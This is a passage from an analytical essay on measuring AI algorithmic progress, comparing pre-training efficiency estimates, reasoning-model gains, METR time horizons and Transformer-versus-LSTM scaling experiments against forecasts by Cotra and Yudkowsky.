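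Progress can also look smooth on one measure and abrupt on another. *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024) gives the example of context length, the amount of text a model can take into account at once. Log perplexity fell fairly steadily, while context lengths grew slowly until around 2022 and then rose dramatically after the introduction of FlashAttention, a more efficient way to compute attention in Transformers.

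The Transformer estimate shows roughly how much one jump can change a measured rate. Without its factor of 9.6, the 22,000-fold gain would have been about 2,300-fold, a halving every 9.7 months. With a second advance of the same size, it would have been about 210,000-fold, a halving every 6.1 months. All three rates are much faster than Cotra's, so this one breakthrough cannot explain her slower rate. But the largest of the three totals is 92 times the smallest, and a nine-year period with one Transformer-sized advance is too short to show how often such advances occur. If they arrive at random, once every nine years on average, there is a 37% chance of none in the next nine years and a 26% chance of two or more.

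### Laboratories with different algorithms

The formula gives every model published at the same time the same efficiency, whoever trained it. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, argues that this can bias the estimated rate in either direction. To keep the algebra simple, he leaves out the floor and the model-size term and takes logarithms:

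ln L = ln B − β ln D − β_year (Y − Y₀) − β ε

The new term, ε, measures how far a laboratory's algorithms are ahead of or behind the average for their year. Ho and colleagues' formula does not include this term. The rate of progress they want to estimate is β_year/β.

If laboratories with better algorithms also use more data, the fit attributes the gains from both to data, and the estimate of β is too high. Since datasets have grown over time, the fit also attributes some of the improvement over the years to data, so the estimate of β_year is too low. Both errors make progress look slower than it was. If laboratories with better algorithms use less data, the errors reverse and progress looks faster than it was.

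Whitfill thinks the correlation between dataset size and algorithm quality could plausibly be positive or negative. A company with strong engineers may have both large datasets and good algorithms. But a company with much better algorithms than its rivals can release the leading model without a huge dataset, and may see no reason to collect one. He simulated both cases using the dataset sizes and dates from the study and a true rate of 45% a year. With a correlation of 0.5, the fit gave 16.5% a year, and with a correlation of −0.5 it gave 93%. He cautions that these numbers depend on how much he assumes laboratories differ.

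Whitfill's evidence on the actual size of the bias is the exponent β, which is about 0.37 in experiments that hold the algorithm fixed but 0.04 in Ho and colleagues' estimate. If the whole difference is bias in β, and β_year is right, Ho and colleagues overstate the rate of progress about ninefold. Anson Ho, joint first author of the study, accepted in his Epoch AI newsletter post that the assumption of equal quality is "clearly false" and that the true growth rate might be up to nine times slower. He called the criticism potentially devastating.

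A rate nine times slower would mean a halving every six years instead of every eight months, and a gain of less than threefold over nine years. Cotra's assumed rate would then have been too fast rather than too slow.

There are good reasons to doubt a bias that large. Whitfill himself calls the ninefold figure a first pass because the two exponents could differ for many other reasons. For example, about 80% of the models with known compute used between 4 × 10¹⁷ and 10²² FLOP, and Ho and colleagues point out that scaling laws with quite different exponents look similar over that range.

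Leaving out the floor E may also have lowered the exponents. The exponent of 0.37 describes how data reduces the loss above the floor. With E set to zero, the fitted terms have to describe the whole loss, which falls by a smaller percentage. That would lower β, but it would lower β_year in about the same proportion, so the rate would stay about the same. Ho and colleagues doubted that the missing floor explained the low exponents, because they got similar ones when they included it. However, the floors they then estimated were between zero and about 0.2, far below the 1.69 in Hoffmann's law, so the test may not have separated the floor from the rest of the loss.

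Comparisons of models with similar performance avoid the exponents. Across the two versions of the paper, the compute needed to match particular models, such as GPT-2 and Megatron-LM, halved every 6 to 17 months. In his newsletter post, Ho adds that gpt-oss-20b, released by OpenAI in 2025, used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but did much better on a broad test of knowledge, which implies a gain of two- to fivefold a year. Such comparisons use few models and can still favour laboratories with unusually good methods, but they make a halving time of six years hard to believe. To remove the bias, Whitfill recommends experiments in which researchers randomly assign compute or algorithms.

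### What the data leave out

The study covers only pre-training, so it leaves out improvements in fine-tuning, prompting models to reason step by step, and methods that let a trained model search for answers. Loss on Wikipedia text would be a poor measure of these improvements, because they mainly help with tasks such as programming and mathematics. MIRI's post, which includes post-training, estimates gains of 16- to 60-fold a year for 2023 to 2025.

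Within pre-training, the formula cannot separate better algorithms from better data. If a developer removes worthless text and needs half as many tokens as a result, the fit shows the same gain as it would for a method that learns twice as fast. Ho and colleagues cite a test in which adding Wikipedia and other high-quality text to a model's training data, without increasing the total amount, lowered perplexity on WikiText from 8.27 to 5.59. They estimate that a year of algorithmic progress lowers perplexity by about 10%, so this change was equivalent to nearly four years of progress. They think such cases are rare in their dataset because about 85% of the models had trained on the benchmarks' own training text. Using only those models, the estimated halving time is 5.7 months.

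The most serious gap for a forecaster is the lack of data on old methods at new scales. Separating the effect of time from the effect of compute requires models from different years with similar budgets, and models from the same year with very different ones, but budgets and methods advanced together. A reply in the discussion of *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, a post about the vision study, explains that the missing models are hard to supply because techniques for large models often do worse than older ones when scaled down, and because nobody has much incentive to make modern algorithms work well on tiny budgets.

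Ho and colleagues therefore never observed a 22,000-fold gain, or even a 10,000-fold one, between any two models in their data. They calculated the total by extending the fitted rate across nine years, which assumes that a 2014 method would have kept improving with compute at scales where nobody had tried it. Gundlach and colleagues later tested part of that assumption by training old and new designs side by side.

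## 2024 to 2026: reasoning models as a test of both views

The efficiency estimates for language models covered pre-training up to 2023. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the first reasoning models, which got most of their advantage from what happened after pre-training. If progress was gradual, a new method should have made little difference to the existing trend, whereas if Yudkowsky was right, a new way of using compute should have let models gain abilities with less training compute than the trend implied.

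### A second stage of training

To make a reasoning model, developers start with an ordinary pre-trained model and give it problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics questions with known answers or programming tasks with tests. The model writes out its working, called a chain of thought, before it answers. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the parameters to make the kinds of working that led to correct answers more likely. After this training the model writes much longer chains of thought, so it uses more compute on each answer. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which it made by applying this training to DeepSeek-V3, a pre-trained model released a few weeks earlier.

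The formula that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues published in March 2024 covers only pre-training and leaves out the compute used per answer. The second stage also took little compute. Anson Ho and Arden Berg, in Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025), think the early reasoning models most likely took less than 20% more training compute than their non-reasoning counterparts. A forecaster who entered o1 and its likely predecessor, GPT-4o, into the formula would have got almost the same prediction for both.

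### Amodei's two kinds of shift

Amodei's *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, published a week after R1 came out, distinguishes two ways new methods help. One is to shift the curve, which means getting the same result for less money. He says that every leading company regularly finds small savings of about 1.2x, sometimes 2x, and once in a while about 10x. He guesses that the curve now shifts by about 4x a year.

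*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 essay, compares this figure with Epoch AI's halving time of 8 months. A gain of 4x a year is a halving every six months, which is close to Epoch's estimate, but the two may not measure the same thing. Amodei starts from 1.68x a year, which matches Hernandez and Brown's 16-month halving time. He says that progress has probably sped up and that the older figure leaves out hardware and efficiency. If his 4x includes better chips, the part due to algorithms is less than 4x.

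Amodei's example of a paradigm shift is a change in what developers scale. From 2020 to 2023 they mainly scaled pre-training, and in 2024 they also began to scale reinforcement learning on chains of thought. He therefore thought the public should have reacted to DeepSeek's V3 rather than its R1. V3 contained impressive engineering, though its cost was no lower than expected from the existing trend, and R1 essentially replicated o1.

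The distinction matters to forecasters because a new kind of scaling is cheap at first. Amodei wrote that spending $1 million instead of $0.1 million on the second stage, reinforcement learning, was enough for huge gains. If pre-training costs $100 million, raising the reinforcement learning budget a hundredfold, from $0.1 million to $10 million, adds only about 10% to the total cost. The next tenfold increase nearly doubles the total, and the one after that multiplies it by 5.5. Capability should therefore rise unusually fast for a while, then slow down once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of the budget.

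### A gain of about tenfold

Ho and Berg estimated the compute-efficiency gain of o1 over GPT-4o. They plotted the test scores of OpenAI's GPT models against training compute and fitted an S-shaped curve. They then found the compute at which the curve reaches o1's score and divided it by GPT-4o's compute. On GPQA Diamond, a set of doctoral-level multiple-choice science questions, the result was about 9. They did the same for two sets of competition mathematics problems, for other OpenAI models, and for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. The estimates ranged from about 1 to 100, with a central value of about 10.

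At a halving time of 8 months, a tenfold gain takes a little over two years. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues attribute a gain of about the same size to the Transformer, though they measured it on different tests.

The figure is rough, partly because Ho and Berg had to guess which models form a pair. For example, o3 may derive from GPT-4.1 instead of GPT-4o. Their curve also counts gains from better pre-training methods in the later GPT models as gains from compute. The curve is therefore too steep and probably understates how much compute the older method alone would have needed. The largest gains correspond to training runs that nobody could carry out, because there is not enough text.

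Some of the gain comes from longer answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet works with or without "extended thinking", so Ho and Berg could separate the effect of training from that of longer reasoning. The two contributed about equally on a logarithmic scale, roughly threefold each, and extended thinking made the model's output 10 to 20 times longer. In the formula S = k log C + m log R + b, where R is the compute per answer, m is therefore 0.4 to 0.5 times k. A threefold saving in training thus requires 10 to 20 times as much output whenever someone uses the model.

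For this reason, people disagree about whether to count the whole gain as algorithmic progress. In the discussion of MIRI's post on catch-up progress, one participant compared reasoning training to the Transformer, which any analyst would count, but acknowledged that the comparison might be improper if compute at the time of use was replacing training compute.

### Dating the acceleration

A tenfold gain could have been a single jump, after which progress continued at its old pace. Testing whether the pace also changed requires a measure that spans many years, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which applies the method of the *Rosetta Stone* paper to new models as they appear. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* fitted two straight lines, meeting at a break, to the scores of the 17 models that set a record on the index between December 2021 and December 2025. In the best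 fit, the record rose by 8.3 points a year before 8 April 2024 and by 15.5 points a year afterwards, which Epoch AI describes as a 90% acceleration. In resampled data, the later rate was between 1.3 and 3.1 times the earlier one.

The break came five months before o1-preview. The 90% interval for its date runs from March 2023 to 19 August 2024, so it ends before the release of any reasoning model. Taken literally, this means reasoning models did not start the acceleration.

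However, the fit requires the two lines to meet, so it can represent a change in slope but not a jump. If the record jumped with the first reasoning models and then rose faster, a line through the later points, extended backwards, would meet the earlier line before the jump. Epoch AI later fitted separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models, using data to September 2026. When OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, the reasoning line was 4.7 points above the non-reasoning line. The reasoning line rises by 14 points a year and the other by 6, so if the reasoning line is extended backwards, they meet in early February 2024. A fit that requires the lines to meet could therefore put the break in early 2024 even if nothing had changed until that September.

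The same data give some support for an earlier change. The record among non-reasoning models rose by only 0.3 points in the year after GPT-4, then by 11 points from February 2024 to February 2025, so progress sped up among models without reasoning training too. However, GPT-4 may have been so far ahead that the following year looks unusually slow, and its score is uncertain by several points. Some later non-reasoning models also learned from reasoning models. DeepSeek, for example, trained V3 partly on the outputs of an early version of R1. The evidence for a jump in late 2024 is fairly good, but it is much less clear how much reasoning models contributed to the steeper trend.

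### A jump spread over two releases

The individual scores show how the change arrived. Claude 3.5 Sonnet held the record before o1-preview and o1-mini came out.

| Model | Developer | Release | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 20 June 2024 | 130.0 |
| o1-preview | OpenAI | 12 September 2024 | 135.8 |
| o1-mini | OpenAI | 12 September 2024 | 136.6 |
| o1 | OpenAI | 17 December 2024 | 142.7 |
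| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 20 January 2025 | 139.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | Google DeepMind | 21 January 2025 | 136.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 24 February 2025 | 141.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google DeepMind | 31 March 2025 | 144.6 |
| o3 | OpenAI | 16 April 2025 | 147.1 |

The record rose by 6.6 points with o1-mini and by another 6.0 with o1. It rose about as much in those six months as it would have in two years on the non-reasoning trend. The next two records added only 2.0 and 2.4 points.

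Rivals needed four to six months to copy the method. R1 scored higher than o1-preview but 3 points lower than o1, and a Google model took the record in March. Amodei expected rivals to copy quickly while the second stage was cheap, because any company with a strong pre-trained model could afford it. He expected this to end as spending rose. R1 also allows a cleaner comparison than o1, because DeepSeek had released V3, the model R1 started from. R1 scored 6.6 points higher than V3, which was less than four weeks older.

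Reasoning models were built from existing methods. AlphaGo had used reinforcement learning in 2016, companies already trained language models with a small amount of it after pre-training, and users had been prompting models to reason step by step. A forecaster in 2023 could have listed all of these methods without knowing how much progress they would produce together, or when.

### Time horizons

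METR, an organisation that evaluates the abilities and risks of AI models, measures progress by the length of the tasks models can complete. It times skilled people on tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, then estimates the task length at which each model succeeds half the time. In METR's original data, from March 2025, this time horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, or 3.3x a year. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) revised the set of tasks. *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, a post about the revision, puts recent growth at about 10x a year, doubling in under four months, compared with about 3x a year before 2024.

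The size of the break depends partly on the tasks. When Epoch AI looked for a break in METR's earlier data, it found an acceleration of only 40%, in October 2024, compared with more than 90% for the change from 3.3x to 10x a year. METR says the trend is somewhat sensitive to the mix of tasks.

Part of the break may also come from measuring difficulty in human time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 models and found that, among tasks that take people about 2 to 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 therefore takes much less improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

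Leading models were passing through this range in 2024. METR's earlier estimates put o1-preview at 22 minutes and o1 at 39. But the fast pace continued beyond this range. GPT-5, released in August 2025, reached 2 hours and 17 minutes, so the horizon had doubled about every four months since o1. At the older pace of one doubling every seven months, it would have reached only about 84 minutes. The change of scale could explain some of the acceleration in 2024, but not the fast pace afterward.

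Errors in the human completion times affect the time horizons more than their growth rate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for these errors in several ways, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% each time. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. METR had measured human times for 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours and estimated the rest.

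METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that its tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. It also says that the tasks are cleaner than real work, and that models do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when an automatic test does. On 20 November 2026 METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some abilities continue to improve exponentially. Models remained weaker at work that required judgement. When METR asked them to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

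### Whether the new rate has lasted

*METR time horizons now 10x/year* predicted that progress would slow again in 2026 or 2027, when reinforcement learning would make up a sizeable part of compute spending. The Epoch index showed no such slowdown by mid-2026. The record score rose almost linearly, by 14 points a year, from o1-mini to Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026. Extending the trend for non-reasoning models to that month gives a score of about 144, while the actual record was 162.5. At that trend's rate, reaching 162.5 would have taken almost three more years.

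Progress at Anthropic appears to have sped up again. METR spent eleven weeks in 2026 examining the company's internal data. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's finding that scores on Anthropic's version of the index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributes around 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, but considers that share very uncertain.

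Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful. METR also cautions that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate any later acceleration. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement) that the public models alone could fit a single jump, at Claude Mythos, in an otherwise unchanged rate of progress. The unreleased models that METR saw do not fit that reading. If METR is right about the cause, progress can depart from its trend without a new paradigm, because better tools speed up work on the existing one.

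### One paradigm or two

Karnofsky had doubted that a new paradigm would dominate by 2040, and reasoning models do not count against his view if "paradigm" is defined strictly. They are pre-trained Transformers that learn by gradient descent, and their gain on most tests is equivalent to multiplying training compute by a finite factor. Scott Alexander later judged the change too small to count as a paradigm shift.

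A defender of steady rates can add that the rate measured from 2014 to 2023 already includes one advance of this size, the Transformer, and that a second one seven years later roughly fits the average. But that rate measures progress in reducing loss on text, which reasoning training does not aim to do, so the second advance would add to the progress already forecast.

The case for a paradigm shift rests on a fall in training compute. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI concentrated on post-training a smaller model. Yet GPT-5 scored 12 points higher on the index. A forecaster who expected scores to rise with training compute, plus a steady allowance for better pre-training, would have predicted far too low a score. Developers had also begun to scale something new, as Amodei said, and the record score rose more than twice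 as fast as the trend under the old method.

Yudkowsky had predicted something close to this in general terms. Developers used compute differently and needed less of it for training, so an estimate based on the old method was too high. He had also suspected that something other than gradient descent on large networks would produce AGI, and reasoning models do not support that. This is one case in which an estimate erred in the direction critics predicted, and it involves the kinds of task where the new method works best.

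### Where the break appears

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to earlier data on each of four measures and scored them mainly by how well they predicted the following six months. On three of the measures (the Epoch index, METR's horizon and an index of mathematics tests), the best choice was separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, with a jump between them and a slope two to three times as steep for reasoning models. Several other accelerating curves also predicted well, so the test does not establish that reasoning models caused the acceleration. Developers had also increased reinforcement learning and the compute used per answer within the same few months.

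In the fourth measure, WeirdML V2, models get five attempts to write working machine-learning code without outside tools. A single straight line predicted best on this measure, perhaps because developers have not focused on tasks of this kind. However, only about a year of data precedes reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a break in the trend.

| Measure | What happened when reasoning models arrived |
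|---|---|
| Loss on text, predicted from parameters, data and year | Nothing that the formula could represent |
| OpenAI's training compute | Fell from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Jump, then 14 points a year instead of 6 |
| METR's time horizon | Doubling about every four months instead of seven |
| Mathematics index | Jump, then faster growth |
| WeirdML V2 | No visible acceleration |
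| Guessing where a photograph was taken; creative writing | Little improvement |

The last row comes from Ho and Berg, who found essentially no improvement on about a tenth of the tests they examined. Reinforcement learning needs a way to tell success from failure, so gains should be smaller where answers are hard to check. This does not explain the results on AidanBench, a test of open-ended creative answers, where several reasoning models beat GPT-4.5 even though it probably took more compute to train.

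Even on one measure, the size of the break depends on the starting point a forecaster chooses and how they interpret the scale. The earlier rate on the Epoch index is 8 points a year if the data start in 2021 but 6 if they start with GPT-4, which makes the same later progress look like a sharper break. *General capability*, a forum post about measuring AI progress, compares the index to IQ, where a rise from 85 to 100 is not really the same increase as one from 115 to 130. The distance between two scores comes from the assumptions behind the index, so a rise in points per year need not mean an equal rise in the pace of useful improvement.

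Much computer work has no automatic test, so the least studied tasks matter most when forecasting AI that does most of this work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam uses OpenAI's records of its own research to argue that extrapolations of METR's trend greatly overestimate AI's performance on real work. The length of task that OpenAI's models completed 80% of the time grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than those extrapolations predicted. Four months at one company cannot establish a trend, but forecasters who base their rate of progress on checkable tasks should expect slower progress on this kind of work.

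## 2025 to 2026: what the steady trend is made of

Before reasoning models arrived, pre-training seemed to improve at a steady pace. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated the total gain up to 2023 at about 22,000-fold, but they fitted a rate to published results and did not trace it to particular inventions. From late 2025, other researchers looked for those inventions by training models with old and new methods and comparing the results. A steady rate describes the process fairly well if the gain came from many small improvements. If it came from a few large changes instead, the critics are right about how AI advances, but the smoothness of the total still has to be explained.

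### Small improvements fall short

Gundlach and colleagues began with ablations on a small Transformer with 3.6 million parameters. In each ablation, they replaced one modern component with an older one, retrained the model and measured the efficiency gain from the modern component.

| Change | Efficiency gain |
|---|---|
| Normalising signals before the attention step instead of after it | 1.87x |
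| AdamW, which adapts the step size for each parameter, instead of plain gradient descent | 1.67x |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal encoding of each token's position | 1.44x |
| SwiGLU instead of GeLU as the network's activation function | 1.17x |
| A simpler normalisation formula (RMSNorm) | 1.09x |
| Newer schedules for the learning rate | Under 1.05x |

These gains overlap, so multiplying them together overstates their combined effect. The team also built a "Retro" Transformer with four older components at once. Multiplying the separate gains gives a prediction that the modern version should be 3.55 times as efficient, but it was 1.33 times as efficient according to the fitted curves and 2.7 times according to individual training runs. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might run far worse than it did in a Model T.

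Switching from an LSTM, the recurrent design that Transformers replaced, to a modern Transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.9. The team used other researchers' estimates for improvements it had not tested: up to 2x for mixture-of-experts, about 3x for better datasets and 1.6x for better ways of splitting text into tokens. Multiplied together, these gains come to about 76x, and the gain the team wanted to explain was 290 times larger than that.

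### A gain that grows with compute

The ablations compared models at around 10¹⁵ FLOP, roughly a ten-millionth of the budget that Gundlach and colleagues use to represent 2023. They therefore trained LSTMs and Transformers of many sizes, up to 20 to 30 million parameters, on the same text, and tuned the learning rate separately for each design. The Transformer's lead widened as compute grew. In the first version of the paper, as Ho reports in his Epoch AI newsletter post, the lead was 6.3x at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26x at 3 × 10¹⁶. The latest version fits these curves, where L is the loss and C is training compute:

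Transformer: L = 1.9 + 86.2 / C^0.093

LSTM: L = 1.9 + 39.7 / C^0.067

When a developer gives the Transformer ten times as much compute, an LSTM needs about 24 times as much as before to match it, so the Transformer's efficiency advantage grows 2.4-fold. The Retro Transformer's exponent is 0.089, close to the modern Transformer's. Most of the change in the exponent therefore came with the Transformer itself rather than with later refinements.

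The other change that matters more at scale is the balance between model size and data. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI advised that a developer with a hundred times the compute should make the model 29 times larger and use 3.5 times as much text. Hoffmann's 2022 scaling law implies a model 8 times larger and 12.5 times as much text for the same increase in compute. This correction, usually called Chinchilla after a model that Hoffmann's team trained, makes little difference at 10²⁰ FLOP but matters more as compute grows.

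For 2023, Gundlach and colleagues assume a compute budget of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. Their extrapolation to that budget gives gains of 352x from the Transformer, 3.7x from the Chinchilla correction and 2.6x from improvements that work equally well at any scale. Together these make about 3,360x, with the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction supplying 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. The 22,000x estimate is 6.5 times larger, and better data or untested improvements might explain the difference.

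The total is much less certain than the finding that two changes dominate it. With the fitted losses at 10¹⁶ FLOP held fixed, making the difference between the two exponents 25% smaller or larger changes the total to 485-fold or 35,860-fold. Few researchers have studied how LSTMs scale, so better settings might reduce the difference between the exponents. The Chinchilla figure comes from formulas and assumes that developers had followed Kaplan's advice. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated only 1.6x for PaLM.

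They had also credited the Transformer with a gain of only 9.6x, at a budget far above 10²² FLOP. Their formula had no way to represent a lead that widens with scale, so it could count the widening as yearly progress.

### How one invention can look like steady progress

Suppose the Transformer's gain over the LSTM grows as C^0.4, where C is training compute, and C grows fourfold a year, which matches the six-month doubling time that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues cite. The gain then grows about 1.7x (4^0.4) a year, even if nobody invents anything after the Transformer. Gundlach and colleagues get a similar figure, 63% a year, when they compare increasingly large mixture-of-experts Transformers with LSTMs, but zero when they compare them with ordinary Transformers.

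A rare change of method can look like steady yearly progress if its benefit grows with compute and compute grows steadily. For this reason, Steven Byrnes, who studies AI safety, argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that the eight-month halving time is mostly "a weird artifact" of how it was estimated. That is a little harsh, because a developer with a growing budget did save more each year by not using LSTMs, but the saving isn't evidence of a stream of new inventions.

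This supports the critics' account of how AI advances, but it can push a forecast in the opposite direction from what they expect. Cotra started from the compute that 2020 methods would need, and the leading language methods that year were already Transformers. The Transformer scaling law already includes the gains from larger budgets, so Transformers' growing lead over LSTMs cannot reduce the compute requirement again.

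The forecaster from the earlier example has to close a gap of four orders of magnitude. She expects efficiency gains to close 0.3 orders of magnitude a year and larger budgets to close 0.5, so she concludes that the target is five years away. If 0.2 of her 0.3 comes from the Transformer's growing lead over LSTMs, new methods close only 0.1 a year, and the target is 6.7 years away rather than five.

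Another method with a steeper slope would help her, and mixture-of-experts may be one. Gundlach and colleagues count it as a constant 2x gain, but Forethought cites one scaling study that puts the gain at 7x with 10²² FLOP and another that puts it at 20x with 10²⁰ FLOP. The estimates differ, but in each study the gain grows with compute.

Forethought's post argues that scale dependence could raise or lower estimates of future progress. If compute stopped growing, progress would probably be slower than the usual rates imply, because growing budgets produced much of the measured gain. But with larger budgets, researchers may also find useful methods that nobody could have recognised at smaller scales, which would make the past rate a poor guide to future discoveries.

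### Yudkowsky's GPT-2 test

Yudkowsky had thought it absurd that techniques from before 2017 could match GPT-2 with only about twice its compute, as Cotra's halving time implied. Gundlach and colleagues do not test this, but the two measurements from their first version allow a rough calculation:

1. From 10¹⁵ to 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, compute grows 30-fold and the Transformer's gain over the LSTM grows from 6.3 to 26, or 4.1-fold.
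2. If the gain is a power of compute, the exponent is log 4.1 / log 30, or about 0.417.
3. GPT-2 took about 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, which is 50,000 times the compute in the larger measurement.
4. The gain grows by another factor of 50,000^0.417, or about 91, and 26 × 91 is about 2,400.

By this calculation, an LSTM would need about 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to match GPT-2. At Cotra's 2020 price of 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, the run would cost about $36 million.

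The calculation extrapolates a line through two points by nearly five orders of magnitude, and GPT-2's training compute is uncertain. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026), Gundlach quotes an Epoch AI estimate of about 1 or 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, depending on whether OpenAI went through the training text 10 or 20 times. The experiments also used a newer Transformer than GPT-2's. Replacing it with the Retro Transformer, whose components are closer to GPT-2's, gives a gain of about 700x on the latest fitted curves.

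GPT-2's training was also wasteful. In 2024 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy matched its performance with about a third of the compute, partly because he had better data. If the Retro Transformer needs only a third of GPT-2's compute to reach the same performance, an LSTM needs about 160 times GPT-2's compute.

| Basis of the estimate | Compute for an LSTM to match GPT-2, relative to GPT-2's own |
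|---|---|
| Halving every two to three years | 1.6–2x |
| Halving every eight months | 8x |
| Gain stops growing after 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP | 26x |
| Latest curves, Retro Transformer, allowing for wasteful training | 160x |
| Latest curves, Retro Transformer | 700x |
| Latest curves, modern Transformer | 1,600x |
| Power law through two points | 2,400x |

Comparisons from 2017 suggest that the highest figures are too high. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* takes these comparisons from the paper that introduced the Transformer, which tested it on translation. A Transformer trained with 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP did at least as well as a rival system trained with 23 times as much compute, and one trained with 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP matched a rival trained with 52 times as much. The power law predicts gains of about 185x and 415x at those amounts of compute. The comparison is loose because the rivals were not plain LSTMs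 and the task was different. But if the gain grew from 52x with the same exponent, it would reach about 300x at GPT-2's scale.

Yudkowsky was therefore very probably right that twofold was far too low, and even the eight-month halving time gives too small a figure. But the multiple does appear to be finite, so effective compute can represent the change from LSTMs to Transformers.

### Other measurements of algorithms

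*Rethinking LLM Advancement*, from the University of Chicago's Existential Risk Laboratory (XLab), sorts improvements by whether their benefit depends on compute. Josephson (2025), one of the study's authors, says in the summary *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that compute-dependent advances account for perhaps 99% of the historical gain. Multiplying the study's estimates gives about 670x to 3,850x for the compute-dependent advances and 2.8x for the others, which makes the compute-dependent share 86–89% on a logarithmic scale. This is close to the 88% from Gundlach and colleagues, though XLab's figures come mostly from published comparisons of different models, with little control for other differences between them.

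XLab also ran its own experiments, with models of about 50 million and 110 million parameters. Two methods that it classed as compute-dependent were 0.52x and 0.67x as efficient as the baseline in the smaller model, and 0.96x and 0.93x as efficient in the larger one. The improvement with model size fits the classification, but neither method beat the baseline.

The supposedly independent improvements fit less well. Three of them together gave a 3.5x gain in the smaller model but only 1.8x in the larger one. Two model sizes are too few to establish a trend, but the drop is a reason not to assume that a gain in a small model will hold in a large one.

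Gundlach used a public competition to estimate progress at a fixed model size and with fixed data. In the NanoGPT speedrun, contestants compete to train a model about the size of the smallest GPT-2 to a set loss as quickly as possible. They may change the architecture and the training method, and almost all the time they saved came from using fewer operations. He estimates that efficiency improved by about 1.6x a year from 2019 to 2026, which halves the computation needed every 18 months.

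This is close to the 1.58x a year that he derives from the earlier paper for models with 10¹⁸ FLOP, but the match is partly luck. The paper's figure covers 2012 to 2023 and includes the arrival of the Transformer, whereas the speedrun starts from a Transformer. For 2019 to 2023, which both cover, the paper's results imply a total gain of 2.85x and the speedrun's rate implies 6.8x. The competition also began only in 2024, so a yearly rate since 2019 assumes that the contestants' progress fairly represents the field's. Some of their tricks probably work only for small models.

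Byrnes estimates a slower rate, about 30% a year. He guesses that improvements to the core training algorithm since 2018, excluding the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction, amount to a gain of less than 10x. He allows 3x for mixture-of-experts, less than 1.5x for five smaller changes that Gundlach and colleagues covered, and 2x for changes they missed. His figure also excludes methods that let models handle long texts, which he considers very important but cannot quantify.

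He also doubts Amodei's guess of 4x a year, which would come to about 16,000-fold if it had held for seven years. He suspects double counting. When a company buys more chips, the share of their capacity it uses may drop from 60% to 40% until engineers bring it back up. Someone could count that recovery as a 1.5x algorithmic gain, even though it is already included in the count of additional compute. Commenters suggested that Amodei meant only the current rate, which would remove much of the disagreement.

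As a check, Byrnes considers nanochat, a small model by Karpathy that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. It costs $73 to train, while GPT-2 cost about $43,000, a roughly 600-fold drop in seven years. Byrnes suggests this drop could break down into factors of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from better use of the hardware and 8 from better data.

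Only the algorithms and the data reduce the number of operations. Together they reduce it 40x, a halving every 16 months, which happens to match the rate that Hernandez and Brown found for image classifiers. But the split is a guess. Gundlach estimates that hardware became 11 times cheaper between 2019 and 2024 alone, which would leave 55x for everything else instead of 100x.

### Better data

Byrnes's largest factor is data, which Gundlach and colleagues did not test. Beren Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that forecasters apply the label "algorithmic" to all progress that compute does not explain, although much of it comes from better training text. His main example is Qwen3, a 2025 model with almost the same architecture and training setup as the 2023 model Llama 2. He attributes Qwen3's far better performance almost entirely to a larger dataset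 that its developers aimed at the abilities people test. He says he is relying on experience and has no detailed evidence. He proposes an experiment that would test each combination of old and new training methods with old and new data.

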